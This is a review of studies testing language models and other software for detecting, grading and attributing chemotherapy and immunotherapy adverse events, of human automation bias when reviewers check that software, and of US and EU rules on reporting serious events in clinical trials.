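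In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Precision Monitoring of Chemotherapy-Induced Toxicities* (2024), Ruiz Sarrias, Martínez del Prado and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 13 oncologists on 30 patient accounts. The accounts were invented, recorded as audio and then transcribed, so they lacked the contradictions and copied text of real records. GPT-4 was still much less accurate at choosing an exact grade than at choosing between none, mild and severe. Gallifant and colleagues' system had the same difficulty with real notes.

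| Study | Coarser task | Score | Finer task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Esophagitis or not | F1 0.92 | None, grade 1, or grades 2–3 | F1 0.74 |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Current event or not | F1 0.92 | Grades 0–5 | F1 0.66 |
| Ruiz Sarrias and colleagues | None, mild or severe | 81.5–85.7% correct | Grades 0–4 | 64.4–64.6% correct |

Part of this fall is unavoidable, because a task with six possible answers has more ways to go wrong than one with two. But the fall is so large that a developer's detection score is a poor guide to how well the software grades severity.

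Training a model on graded notes improves its grading but still leaves many errors. After Khanmohammadi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on notes about prostate radiotherapy, its F1 rose from 48% to 53% for grade 1, from 68% to 71% for grade 2 and from 56% to 71% for grade 3. The two human experts agreed on 92% of the notes (kappa 0.88), so disagreement between them does not explain the remaining errors. The notes came from only 45 men, and it is unclear from the abstract whether one man's notes could appear in both the training and test sets. If they could, the scores for new patients would probably be lower.

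Software does much better when a clinician has already written the grade in the note. Guillot, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes*, used a 2023 version of GPT-4 on notes about CAR-T therapy, which treats patients with their own modified immune cells. The model extracted the grade of cytokine release syndrome, a dangerous inflammatory reaction, with 97% accuracy, and the grade of a related nerve toxicity with 91%. These figures measure how well the model copies grades, but the grade was missing 62% of the time for cytokine release syndrome and 56% of the time for the nerve toxicity. For a wider list of expected adverse events, the model's accuracy in naming the event was only 62%.

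Two evaluators checked the model's answers for 50 of those notes, marking them true or false. This is quicker than labelling the notes first, but evaluators who see the model's answer first may be more inclined to accept it and less likely to notice what it left out.

These grading tests all used models from 2025 or earlier, so a current model may do better. They also covered only text. To test the fixed rules that grade laboratory values, researchers could run them on a finished trial's laboratory file and compare the results with the grades that the hospitals entered. Some differences would be human mistakes, and others would arise because a doctor had considered symptoms or a transfusion. A faulty baseline rule or an outdated threshold would still stand out, because it would cause the same disagreement in many participants.

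### How good overall scores hide missed severe events

*Enhancing Adverse Event Monitoring in Prostate Cancer Care with Large Language Models*, by Shotande, Delikat and colleagues, tested Llama 3.1 on grading adverse events in 60 clinic notes from 47 men. The model's accuracy was 83% and its weighted F1 was 0.84, and the abstract describes the overall performance as high. But F1 was only 0.45 when each grade counted equally. Most of the correct answers were grade 0, and the model tended to grade events above grade 1 too low.

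A weighted average counts each grade in proportion to how often it occurs, so the most common grades largely determine it, while an unweighted average counts every grade equally. This invented example has 1,000 notes.

| Experts' grade | Notes | Software gives the same grade | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 850 | 833 | 98% |
| 1 | 90 | 63 | 70% |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 25% |
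| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

The software is 92% accurate, yet it gives the right grade to only 4 of the 20 notes at grade 3 or 4. Its accuracy would be 91.6% if it got all 20 wrong and 93.6% if it got all 20 right, so a sponsor comparing two products by accuracy could hardly tell these cases apart. The unweighted average of the five shares is 49%, which is at least low enough to show that there is a problem.

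Unweighted averages can also mislead. Gallifant and colleagues assigned an F1 of 1.0 to any grade that had no examples in the test. If a condition had no notes at grade 4 or 5, two of its six scores would be perfect by default, and an average of 0.66 would mean an average of about 0.49 for the grades that did occur. Very small categories can make the average misleadingly low. When Chen and colleagues combined notes by patient, their F1 for the three-way task fell to 0.49, largely because the model misclassified the only patient of the 13 who did not have esophagitis. It correctly identified all eight patients with grade 2 or 3.

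The most informative result is the full table of the experts' grades against the software's, with the number of events in each cell. It shows how many severe events the test included and whether the software graded the missed ones as 2 or 0.

### Deciding seriousness

The evidence on seriousness is more limited. Zitu and colleagues sorted the studies in their review into detection, grading and treatment decisions, but had no category for seriousness.

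*LiSA*, a system for searching the medical literature, includes a seriousness classifier. Its developers found no open dataset to train it on, so medical reviewers labelled 7,776 sentences from PubMed, a database of medical papers, as "serious", "important medical event" or "none". A sentence in a published paper may state outright that a drug caused a fatal reaction, but a trial participant's records may describe the event in one note and the hospital admission in another, and the software has to detect whether the two are connected.

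*Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* used a larger set of records, but one further from clinical trials. The records were 101,239 incident reports from a Canadian health system, which staff had classified by the harm involved. The "high-severity" category covers substantial harm, including death and danger to life. This overlaps with the regulatory definition of a serious event but does not match it, because a moderate reaction that leads to a short hospital admission is serious under that definition but may not involve substantial harm.

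Hospital admissions seem easy for software to find, but the reasons for them are often harder to identify. To select the UCSF patients for *irAE-GPT*, reviewers started with 617 people who had been hospitalized within six months of immunotherapy. They judged that an immune-related event was definitely or probably the reason for admission in only 114 cases. A program that marked a patient's rash as serious because she was in hospital that week would often be wrong.

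### Deciding what caused an event

Software can extract a doctor's opinion about what caused an event, or help form a new one. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) tested the second use in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, using 215 reports of suspected side effects sent to the FDA about drugs already on the market. Because each report can name several drugs and several events, there were 1,562 drug–event pairs to assess.

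MARCA is based on the Naranjo scale, a set of ten questions on topics including timing and other possible causes. The total score classes the drug's role as doubtful, possible, probable or definite. Four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 search the literature, check the drug's label, decide whether the event is an observable sign, and write an assessment of the case. In the test, a junior assessor read their output and assigned the scores, so the results measure the performance of a person using the software. A junior assessor, apparently the same one, also drafted the reference scores, which a senior expert then reviewed. The two sets of scores may therefore agree more than if two independent assessors had produced them.

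MARCA's final classes matched the experts' for 79.4% of the pairs (kappa 0.59). Since the experts classed 867 of the 1,562 pairs as doubtful, a program that always answered "doubtful" would have matched 55.5%. MARCA agreed with the experts on 88% of the pairs they classed as doubtful but only 69% of those they classed as possible, where they suspected the drug more strongly. It called 195 of the 685 possible pairs doubtful. The experts classed only ten pairs as probable and none as definite, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest cases. One report supplied 371 of the pairs, almost a quarter of the total.

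Most of the disagreement was over whether something other than the drug could explain the event (kappa 0.27). MARCA's score on that question was lower than the experts' for 205 pairs and higher for 23, so it more often gave more weight to another explanation than they did. Lopez and colleagues point out that this does not prove the experts right. But in a dose-escalation trial, a system with this tendency could move real toxicities from "possible" to "doubtful" and so remove them from the count.

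When the team showed the model similar cases that experts had scored, its agreement with the experts on other causes rose from 65% to 83%. This may overstate the benefit, because the team tested only 60 pairs, chosen because the model's first answers disagreed with the experts' on at least one question. In such a sample, new answers will tend to agree with the experts more often even if the method adds nothing.

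Reports to the FDA often lack treatment dates and test results, and on five of the ten questions every pair scored zero. A trial investigator would usually have more information and could ask the participant for the rest. MARCA might therefore do better with trial records, but these reports aren't enough to estimate how much better.

### Questions that past records leave open

A test on old records can use information that nobody had when the event began. At Vanderbilt, Bejan and colleagues got the best F1 from GPT-4o by counting an event only if the model flagged it in at least 18 of the patient's notes. This removed many false flags, but a participant whose colitis began yesterday may have only one or two notes about it. The UCSF patients had about seven notes each, so the same rule would have missed nearly all their events. The team also chose the threshold of 18 using the same 100 patients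 it used to score the model, which makes the Vanderbilt result look better than it would on new patients.

Models usually score lower on notes that differ from those they were trained on. When Chen and colleagues tested their model on notes about people with esophageal cancer, its F1 for detecting esophagitis dropped from 0.92 to 0.73. Gallifant and colleagues' system also scored lower on newly written notes. Retraining on local notes can recover some of the loss. Zitu and colleagues describe a Japanese system for breast cancer notes whose F1 rose from 0.51 with no local examples to 0.84 after training on 800. Labeling that many notes at each hospital would be difficult in a 40-hospital trial.

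Grade 4 and 5 events are too rare for most of these tests to measure how well software grades them. The esophagitis study had none, and its test set included only four notes at grade 3. Software that correctly grades four out of four severe events could still have a true success rate as low as 40% (95% confidence interval). To show that the rate is above 90%, it would have to grade 36 severe events without a mistake. If one note in 200 describes such an event, a random sample would need about 7,200 notes to include that many. Developers can instead search for severe cases and add them to the test. This gives a better estimate of sensitivity, but makes precision look too high because severe events are more common in the test than in practice.

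Tests on old notes also miss events that nobody wrote down. If a participant never mentioned her nausea, the experts and the software both label the note "no nausea", and the test counts the software's label as correct. Adverse event data that trial staff collected separately, like those of Bakouny and colleagues, are a better reference standard because an event missing from the notes then counts as a miss. But structured data have gaps too. In the German Stroke Registry, free text contained 1,345 complications that staff had not entered in the matching structured fields, an addition of almost 20%.

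Finally, testing the software alone leaves out the person who acts on its output. Zitu and colleagues found no study that checked whether the software's grades led to the right treatment decision, such as delaying a dose. A reviewer might correct most of the software's mistakes, or accept them and make new ones. The Boston system for skin reactions gives its conclusion to a human reviewer, so Lu and colleagues measured how well people performed with and without the system.

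## What happens when people grade with software

Two research groups in Boston have tested whether software helps people review immune-related adverse events better. In both studies, reviewers with software worked faster and agreed with each other much more often. It is less clear whether they also graded severity more accurately.

### Reviewers with and without software

Gallifant and colleagues tested their grading system in three phases. The first was the test on 263 old notes, where its F1 was 0.92 for detection and 0.66 for grading. In the second, it processed 884 new notes between May and July 2025, but the hospital's doctors didn't see its output. Its F1 for yes-or-no labels was 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones, and it agreed with the human reviewer about severity in only 62% of the notes. The team thinks newer note templates and a wider variety of patients and writing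 styles probably explain the weaker results.

In the third phase, sixteen research coordinators and one research nurse each reviewed 20 of the old notes, ten with the software and ten without, after an hour of training. For every note, they graded six conditions, including colitis and myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle). A computer randomly chose which method each person used first and which ten notes they reviewed with it. This design let the study compare each person's work with and without the software.

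| Measure | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per note | 7.1 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Notes with all six current grades correct | 19% (33 of 170) | 26% (44 of 170) |
| Single grades correct, current and past | 80% | 84% |
| Attribution labels correct | 86% | 93% |
| Agreement on current grades (alpha), first set of notes | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on current grades (alpha), second set of notes | 0.51 | 0.82 |

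The time saving is large, but the software's suggestions may not explain all of it. Assisted reviewers worked on a purpose-built screen with highlighted evidence and keyboard shortcuts, while unassisted reviewers filled in a spreadsheet. A fairer test would give both groups the same screen but show the suggestions to only one group.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The software raised the odds of getting all six current grades right by 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 108%, so the true benefit could be close to zero. Accuracy on single grades rose from 80% to 84%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Eight of the 16 reviewers in that analysis were more accurate with the software, six were less accurate and two did not change. With so few people, the test could easily have missed a real improvement. There is stronger evidence that attribution improved, although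 reviewers only had to find the doctor's opinion in the note.

The reviewers also worked on old notes, which the software had handled better than the new ones. It would probably have given them more wrong suggestions on new notes.

Lu and colleagues asked a simpler question, whether a patient had ever had a skin reaction to immunotherapy over roughly two years of notes. Two pairs of trained reviewers, none of them dermatologists, judged 160 patients. One pair used the notes alone, and the other also saw the software's conclusion and the passages that supported it. A dermatologist who specialises in cancer patients provided the reference standard. The last column comes from a separate test of the software on 100 patients.

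| Measure | Reviewers alone | Reviewers with software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Specificity (share of patients without a reaction correctly cleared) | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.88 | – |
| Agreement between the two reviewers (kappa) | 0.50 | 0.82 | – |

The assisted pair did better on every measure, but each method had only two reviewers, so that pair may simply have been better at the task. The time saving is also uncertain because the reviewers estimated it themselves in a survey. According to the paper's text, the software roughly halved the time per patient, but a figure gives 15 minutes without it and 10 with it, a saving of a third.

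### Agreement and copying

Two reviewers can agree because both are right, or because both accepted the same wrong suggestion. Suppose two reviewers decide whether each of 100 events is severe. Working alone, each classifies 80 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The software also classifies 80 correctly.

| How the reviewers work | Events each gets right | Events they agree on | Events both get wrong |
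|---|---|---|---|
| Without software | 80 | 68 | 4 |
| Both accept every suggestion | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Each corrects half of the software's mistakes and spoils one in 20 of its correct answers | 86 | 82 | 5 |

Reviewers agree most when none of them checks the software's grades. The last column shows another problem with copying. Trials sometimes use a second reviewer to catch the first one's mistakes, but if both copy the software, the second won't catch them.

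Some of the Boston results suggest that reviewers copied the software's grades. In the crossover study, agreement between reviewers on current grades rose steeply, while the share of those grades that were correct rose only from 76% to 81%. Almost a fifth of the assisted grades were still wrong, and the reviewers probably made many of the same mistakes, or they would have agreed less. Before that study, two coordinators used the system for three months on 299 notes. They agreed with the software's grades (kappa 0.89) more than with each other's (0.80). They may have copied the software, but this could also happen if the software was usually right and each coordinator made occasional mistakes.

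Gallifant and colleagues think that reviewers probably did anchor on the suggestions, and they acknowledge that their study could not separate better consistency from complacency. Three measurements could help to do so:

- Reviewers' accuracy on the grades that the software got right, and separately on those it got wrong. People who copy will score very well on the first group and very badly on the second.
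- Each reviewer's own grade before the suggestion appears, and again afterwards. This shows how often the software changed a wrong grade to a right one, and how often it did the reverse.
- The share of deliberately planted mistakes that reviewers catch.

Neither study reports any of these. The first of these may not need a new experiment, because the Boston team built its review screen to log every change a reviewer made to a suggestion.

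The skin study contains some indirect evidence that reviewers did not simply copy the software. The software alone missed 18% of reactions, and the reviewers who used it missed 9%. If both figures applied to the same patients, the reviewers must have found at least half of the reactions that the software missed. By the same reasoning, they must have cleared at least a third of the patients it wrongly flagged. But the figures come from different sets of patients, and the software may have done better on the 160 in the main study. Lu and colleagues could settle this by publishing how the software alone scored on those 160.

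### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The most direct way to measure it is to give people wrong advice on purpose and count how many follow it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases.

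Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If these scores average all six cases, as they appear to, the difference on the three cases with flawed advice was about twice that. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that taught them to evaluate its output critically, so such training does not prevent the problem. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

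An experiment with mammograms is closer to severity grading, because the readers had to place each image on an ordered scale of suspicion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes this study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

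| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced readers got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Training also seemed to protect people in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation of breast imaging, although only about 20 trainee radiologists took part. This matters for trials because the coordinators who often review the notes first are usually not doctors.

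Software's natural mistakes can mislead people too. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists assisted by AI missed the diagnosis in 35 of 312 assessments of slides that contained a carcinoma. The AI-induced mistakes came from only six cases. In four of those, pathologists had found the cancer when they worked without the AI. The software had given all six cases low confidence scores, so a warning was available, but it did not prevent the mistakes.

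These findings apply only partly to severity grading. A reviewer of adverse events can compare a highlighted passage with a written criterion and easily see, for example, that eight extra stools a day should not be grade 2. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. If so, automation bias should be weakest where the grade depends on a number in the note, and stronger where the reviewer has to judge something like whether colitis or another problem kept a participant in hospital.

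According to the same review, showing the software's reasons does not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. The Boston reviewers liked the highlighted passages, but a passage may not support the grade, even if it is genuine. For example, a reviewer who sees "admitted to hospital" highlighted beside "grade 3" may not ask why the participant was admitted.

### Rare mistakes

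People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this effect in people who labelled blocks of images in which the share of targets ranged from 10% to 90%. In one experiment, they missed over half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one.

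Combining several people's answers usually reduced errors, but at 10% it increased misses. A majority vote of three reviewers misses a target whenever at least two of them miss it, so if each reviewer independently misses 60% of the targets, the vote will miss 65%.

People who check software grades are looking for the software's mistakes, which become rarer as the software improves. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* tested how people perform as a model becomes more accurate. Participants searched images for a target letter, aided by boxes drawn by a simulated model. As the boxes became more accurate, people did better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. Those who overestimated a poor model were especially bad at finding targets that had no box.

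Suppose a program gets 20 of 100 severity grades wrong and a reviewer catches 12 of the errors, which leaves eight. A better program gets five wrong, and the reviewer, who now expects it to be right, catches one, which leaves four. The new program is still worth having because the final grades are more accurate, but the reviewer now catches 20% of the errors instead of 60%. A sponsor that tested its reviewers with the old program would overestimate how well they protect participants from the new program's errors.

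In the two experiments with deliberately wrong advice, 50% and 30% of the suggestions in the test cases were wrong. Good grading software would be wrong less often, so its reviewers might be less alert than the physicians and radiologists were. But they would also know that a mistake could harm a real participant, which might make them more careful. No study has yet planted rare mistakes among real severity grades to find out which effect is stronger.

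Reviewers also have to find the events that the software missed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The physicians did about as well with omissions as with false statements, but language models used as checkers had more difficulty with omissions than with false statements. If that also holds for adverse events, a second model that checks the first will leave most of the missed events for the human reviewer to find.

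### After months of use

Each person in the Boston crossover study used the software for ten notes, which took about 40 minutes at the median speed. A coordinator in a real trial might use it every day for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) explains why the results could differ. It defines four effects, illustrated here with invented figures for the share of correct grades in the sixth month of a study.

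| Effect | Comparison in month six | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | People using the software for the first time, against people who have never had it | 88% − 80% = +8 points |
| Habituation | People who have used it for six months, against first-time users | 83% − 88% = −5 points |
| Global | People who have used it for six months, against people who have never had it | 83% − 80% = +3 points |
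| Skilling | People who lose it after six months, against people who have never had it | 77% − 80% = −3 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, a short experiment would find a benefit of eight points, but a hospital would get only three in the long run. Staff would also do worse than before if the software broke down, because they would be out of practice.

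Habituation can also help. A reviewer might learn that the software is unreliable on colitis when a note gives no stool count, and check those grades more carefully. But she might also tire of false flags and start dismissing correct ones. Researchers have to measure behaviour over time to know which happens, but only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with such changes.

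They propose a design in which some people always have the software, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at different times. In a large trial, the sponsor could introduce grading software to different coordinators in different months, then compare new users with experienced ones in the same month, when both are reviewing similar patients. The method assumes that the software stays the same. If the supplier updates it halfway through, the sponsor can't easily tell whether the people or the program changed.

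Crossover studies have a related weakness. Some of the Boston participants reviewed their unassisted notes after using the software, which might have changed how they worked without it. Gallifant and colleagues found no significant effect of order on review time, but with 17 people they could have detected only a large one.

The best available evidence on longer use comes from the two coordinators who reviewed 299 notes. They averaged 161 seconds per note, compared with an estimated 600 without the software, and became faster over time. Their agreement with the software stayed high throughout. The team attributes the increasing speed to learning, but the coordinators could also have been reading less of each note. The study did not report their accuracy, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

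### The deployment at Mass General Brigham

Gallifant and colleagues describe in detail what it took to put the Boston grading system into use at Mass General Brigham, where it is called the irAE-Agent. Between June and August 2025, they interviewed 21 clinicians, engineers and managers who had worked on it. Less than 20% of the effort had gone into prompts and model development, and the rest into tasks such as getting access to the data, validating the results and arranging oversight. All 21 were insiders and the developers wrote the account, so it is more reliable on the amount of work involved than on whether the system is safe.

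The team first spent about six months preparing a reference standard from old notes. Coordinators then tried the system on past records for research. Next, the software ran silently for three months, processing new notes every day while only the project team saw the results. Silent running tests software on current patients without affecting their care, but it can't show how doctors would respond to the flags because doctors never see them.

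The team had set four minimum standards, or gates, in advance.

| Gate | Required | Result over 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for detecting any immune-related event | At least 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Precision | At least 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Median time to alert | Under 2 days | 24 hours |
| Override rate (labels on which a human reviewer disagreed) | Under 10% | 2% |

The system passed all four, but none of them specifically measured the accuracy of severity grades. The 2% override rate also seems hard to reconcile with the later report that the system and the reviewer agreed about severity in only 62% of new notes. The likely explanation is that the system assigns 36 labels to each note and most notes mention few of the six conditions, so most labels record that there is nothing to report.

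The 884 notes had 31,824 labels. The software disagreed with the reviewer about severity in 335 notes, about attribution in 113 and about certainty in 152. If each disagreement involved a single label, they disagreed on 600 labels, or 1.9%. The two figures could therefore describe the same performance. A hospital using the system for dose decisions would need a separate check for events of grade 3 or higher.

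The team also compromised on speed. It had planned to analyse notes as doctors wrote them, but settled for a daily run on a research database that is updated every 24 to 36 hours. This was fast enough for the system's purpose, identifying patients for a biobank (a store of samples and data for research) within 96 hours of a severe event. It would be too slow to give the first warning of myocarditis, which can kill within days. In a trial, such a system could catch events that staff had overlooked, but clinicians would still have to report urgent ones themselves.

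Suppliers also released new versions of the models about every month, and the team had to rebuild parts of the system every few months. The crossover study used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and a hospital starting now would probably choose a newer one. The newer model should make fewer mistakes, but the crossover results can't show how many of its mistakes reviewers would catch.

### Routine use by regulators and companies

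Regulators and companies have used automation in drug safety for decades, but mostly for other tasks. CIOMS dates the first simple, rule-based systems to the late 1990s, when they began to pick out unusual combinations of drugs and adverse events for experts to examine. Its 2025 report lists publicly described systems in routine use:

- VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of adverse event reports, uses software to code medicines and find duplicate reports.
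- The FDA's adverse event database also uses software to find duplicates.
- The Swedish Medical Products Agency and some drug companies use it to sort incoming reports for human review.
- The European Medicines Agency's database and the Dutch drug safety centre Lareb use it to search the medical literature for safety data.

These systems mainly process existing reports, usually about drugs on the market, and none of them assigns severity grades to participants in a trial. Their long use shows that safety organisations can run such software routinely, but is little evidence of how well people would check a proposed CTCAE grade.

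CIOMS notes that many of the systems drug companies use may come from software vendors and have no public description. Some companies could therefore already be grading adverse events with software, without any published figures on its errors or on how often staff correct them.

### A randomised trial in progress

The Boston team is also running a randomised trial, NCT06789601, to test whether its system helps staff register patients in the biobank. According to the trial-tracking site Syfrah (2025), the trial began in June 2025 at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, and aims to enrol 100 people who have received immunotherapy. In the control group, staff rely on their own reading of the records and reports from the treating doctors. In the other group, they also receive a daily list of patients in whom the software has detected a new event.

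One main outcome is feasibility, meaning the software can process a patient's records and report new events every day for at least a week. The other is the share of patients staff register in the biobank. A patient becomes eligible after an immune-related event of grade 3 or 4, and staff have 96 hours to register them. According to a May 2026 TrialX listing, the first 10 to 20 patients serve as a feasibility test and also count in the final analysis.

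The trial will not directly test whether software makes severity grades more accurate or participants safer. Its most relevant measure for adverse event reporting, a secondary outcome, is the share of eligible events that each method captures, judged by an expert's review of the records. That review could reveal severe events that both the doctors and the software missed. But few participants will have severe events, only about ten per group if the rate is one in five. The registry record, last updated in June 2025, lists the trial as recruiting, with completion expected in August 2027.

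## What regulators and official guidance require

The US and European rules on reporting adverse events assign duties to investigators and sponsors, and none mentions software that grades events. Regulators have published separate advice on AI, but little of it deals with severity grades. When a program is the first to detect an event, the trial team therefore has to apply rules written for people.

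### Binding law and advice

In the United States, the binding rules are in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, where section 312.32 covers sponsors and section 312.64 covers investigators. In the European Union, the rules are in the 2014 Clinical Trials Regulation, mainly Article 41 for investigators and Article 42 for sponsors, and they apply directly in every member state.

The FDA also publishes guidance on how it interprets its rules. The FDA's draft *Investigator Responsibilities* (2021) explains that "should" marks a recommendation and that investigators may use another approach if it satisfies the law. The agency published the final version, *Investigator Responsibilities* (2025), in December 2025 with a companion for sponsors. Final guidance is no more binding than a draft, but it replaces the agency's earlier advice.

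The international guidelines ICH E2A, on safety reports, and ICH E6(R3), on running trials, also count as guidance in the United States. The EU regulation tells sponsors and investigators to take "appropriate account" of the ICH guidelines on good clinical practice, so E6(R3) carries more weight in the EU. The CIOMS report on AI in drug safety and the European Medicines Agency's reflection paper on AI have no legal force.

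### Who judges severity, seriousness and cause

The requirement to assign severity grades comes from the trial protocol, which US investigators must follow under section 312.60. None of the four binding provisions itself requires a grade, so a protocol that let software assign grades would not break any explicit rule about grading. But E6(R3) makes a qualified physician responsible for medical decisions in a trial, and stopping a participant's drug because of a grade is a medical decision. Severity also helps determine whether an event is "unexpected", a judgment the FDA leaves to the sponsor.

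The rule for seriousness is clearer. Under the eCFR text, an event is serious if it meets one of the outcome tests "in the view of either the investigator or sponsor". If the two disagree, the event counts as serious and the sponsor must assess it for urgent reporting. A program's label has no legal standing until the investigator or sponsor adopts it. If software marks the woman's colitis "not serious" and the investigator disagrees, the investigator's view prevails. But if nobody reviews the label, a serious event could go unreported.

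The investigator must also give the sponsor an opinion on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused a serious event. The FDA draft lists evidence to consider, including the timing, the way the drug works, and whether the event stopped when the participant came off the drug and returned when they resumed it. For reports to the FDA, the sponsor then makes the final judgement, because it can compare cases from every site. PROMETRIKA's *Final FDA Guidance Documents on Safety Reporting*, an article by a consultancy, notes that under E2A the sponsor should instead report an event if either the investigator or the sponsor suspects the drug. The EU regulation follows the same principle, and its annex forbids the sponsor from downgrading the investigator's opinion.

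The same software error can therefore lead to different reporting in the two systems. Suppose a program wrongly extracts "probable" from a note about a serious and unexpected event, and the investigator signs it without checking. In the United States, the sponsor can conclude that the evidence does not suggest a causal link and send no urgent report. In the EU, the sponsor must send the report, though it can add a dissenting opinion.

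Software that files serious events automatically could also mishandle an exception to urgent reporting. Investigators normally report every serious event urgently, whether or not they suspect the drug. But if a trial of a heart drug counts heart attacks as one of its main outcomes, the investigator reports them on the protocol's schedule unless evidence suggests the drug caused them. The FDA's example of such evidence is a death from anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after a participant takes the drug. If death is a main outcome, software that treated all deaths alike would either file needless urgent reports or delay reporting a death from anaphylaxis.

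Sponsors must also report a clinically important rise in the rate of a serious suspected reaction above the rate in the protocol or the investigator's brochure. If staff found events by hand in earlier trials and software finds them now, better detection, like that reported by staff in Arkansas, could make the drug look more dangerous. A sponsor that switches methods would need to review some records both ways to tell a real rise from better detection.

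### When the reporting clock starts

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigator reports* (2011) requires investigators to report serious events to the sponsor "immediately". The FDA interprets this as soon as feasible after the investigator has the basic facts and recognises that the event is serious, generally within one calendar day. The final guidance keeps this interpretation, according to OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting*.

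Other deadlines start at different points.

| Report | What starts the clock | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator to sponsor, US | The investigator recognises the event as serious and has the basic facts | Generally 1 day |
| Investigator to sponsor, EU | The investigator obtains knowledge of the event | 24 hours |
| Sponsor to FDA, serious and unexpected suspected reaction | The sponsor determines that the event qualifies | 15 days |
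| Sponsor to FDA, if also fatal or life-threatening | The sponsor first receives the information | 7 days |
| Sponsor to the EU database, serious and unexpected suspected reaction | The sponsor becomes aware of the reaction | 15 days, or 7 if fatal or life-threatening |
| Sponsor to regulators, ICH E2A | The sponsor first knows that the case qualifies | 15 days, or 7 if fatal or life-threatening |

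None of these texts settles whether a software flag that nobody has read counts as knowledge, awareness or receipt.

The FDA's wording favours waiting for a person to review a flag before it is reported. An investigator who has not opened a flag has not recognised an event, and the first report should include an opinion on the cause, which only the investigator can give. Treating every flag as a report would also send sponsors many false reports, because most flags for single events were wrong in Bejan and colleagues' tests.

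E6(R3), however, suggests that the duty to report may begin before anyone reads a flag. An investigator should report a serious event immediately after he or she "reasonably becomes aware" of it, and "reasonably" suggests that ignorance is not always an excuse. If a hospital installs software to find serious events and its flags sit unread for a week, an inspector could argue that the investigator should have known. The FDA's seven-day rule is even harder to reconcile with waiting for human review, because a sponsor can receive information without anyone reading it.

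Suppose software flags a possible case of myocarditis on a Friday and sends the flag to both the investigator and the sponsor. Nobody reads it until Monday, when the investigator confirms the event and reports it to the sponsor. The following Saturday, the sponsor determines that the event was serious, unexpected and plausibly due to the drug. The table counts days from that Friday.

| Deadline | Clock starts when a person acts | Clock starts when the flag arrives |
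|---|---|---|
| Investigator to sponsor, EU | Day 4 | Day 1 (missed) |
| Sponsor to regulator, if life-threatening, US and EU | Day 10 | Day 7 |
| Sponsor to EU database, if not life-threatening | Day 18 | Day 15 |
| Sponsor to FDA, if not life-threatening | Day 23 | Day 23 |

The last deadline does not move, because it runs from the sponsor's own determination. The sponsor cannot delay that determination indefinitely, since section 312.32 also requires it to review safety information "promptly". Before a revision in 2010, the 15 days ran from the sponsor's first receipt of the information, and some institutions still count in a similar way. *Reporting adverse events to FDA*, Virginia Commonwealth University's advice for investigators who run their own trials, counts the 15 days from when the investigator is first notified of the event.

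Until a regulator settles the question, the cautious approach is to count the sponsor's reporting deadline from the flag's arrival whenever the software indicates a possible death or danger to life. The FDA recommends that the protocol state how quickly investigators must report serious events. The protocol could also specify who reads the flags, including at weekends, and how soon. If the software sends flags only to the hospital, the sponsor has a stronger case that it received nothing, and that its deadline did not start, until the investigator reported the event. But this arrangement does not get anyone to look at the participant sooner.

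### The FDA's draft framework for AI

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It was still a draft when CIOMS described it in December 2025. The draft covers AI that grades severity when those grades contribute to the safety data a sponsor submits. It excludes software that only makes internal work more efficient and does not affect patient safety or the reliability of a study's results.

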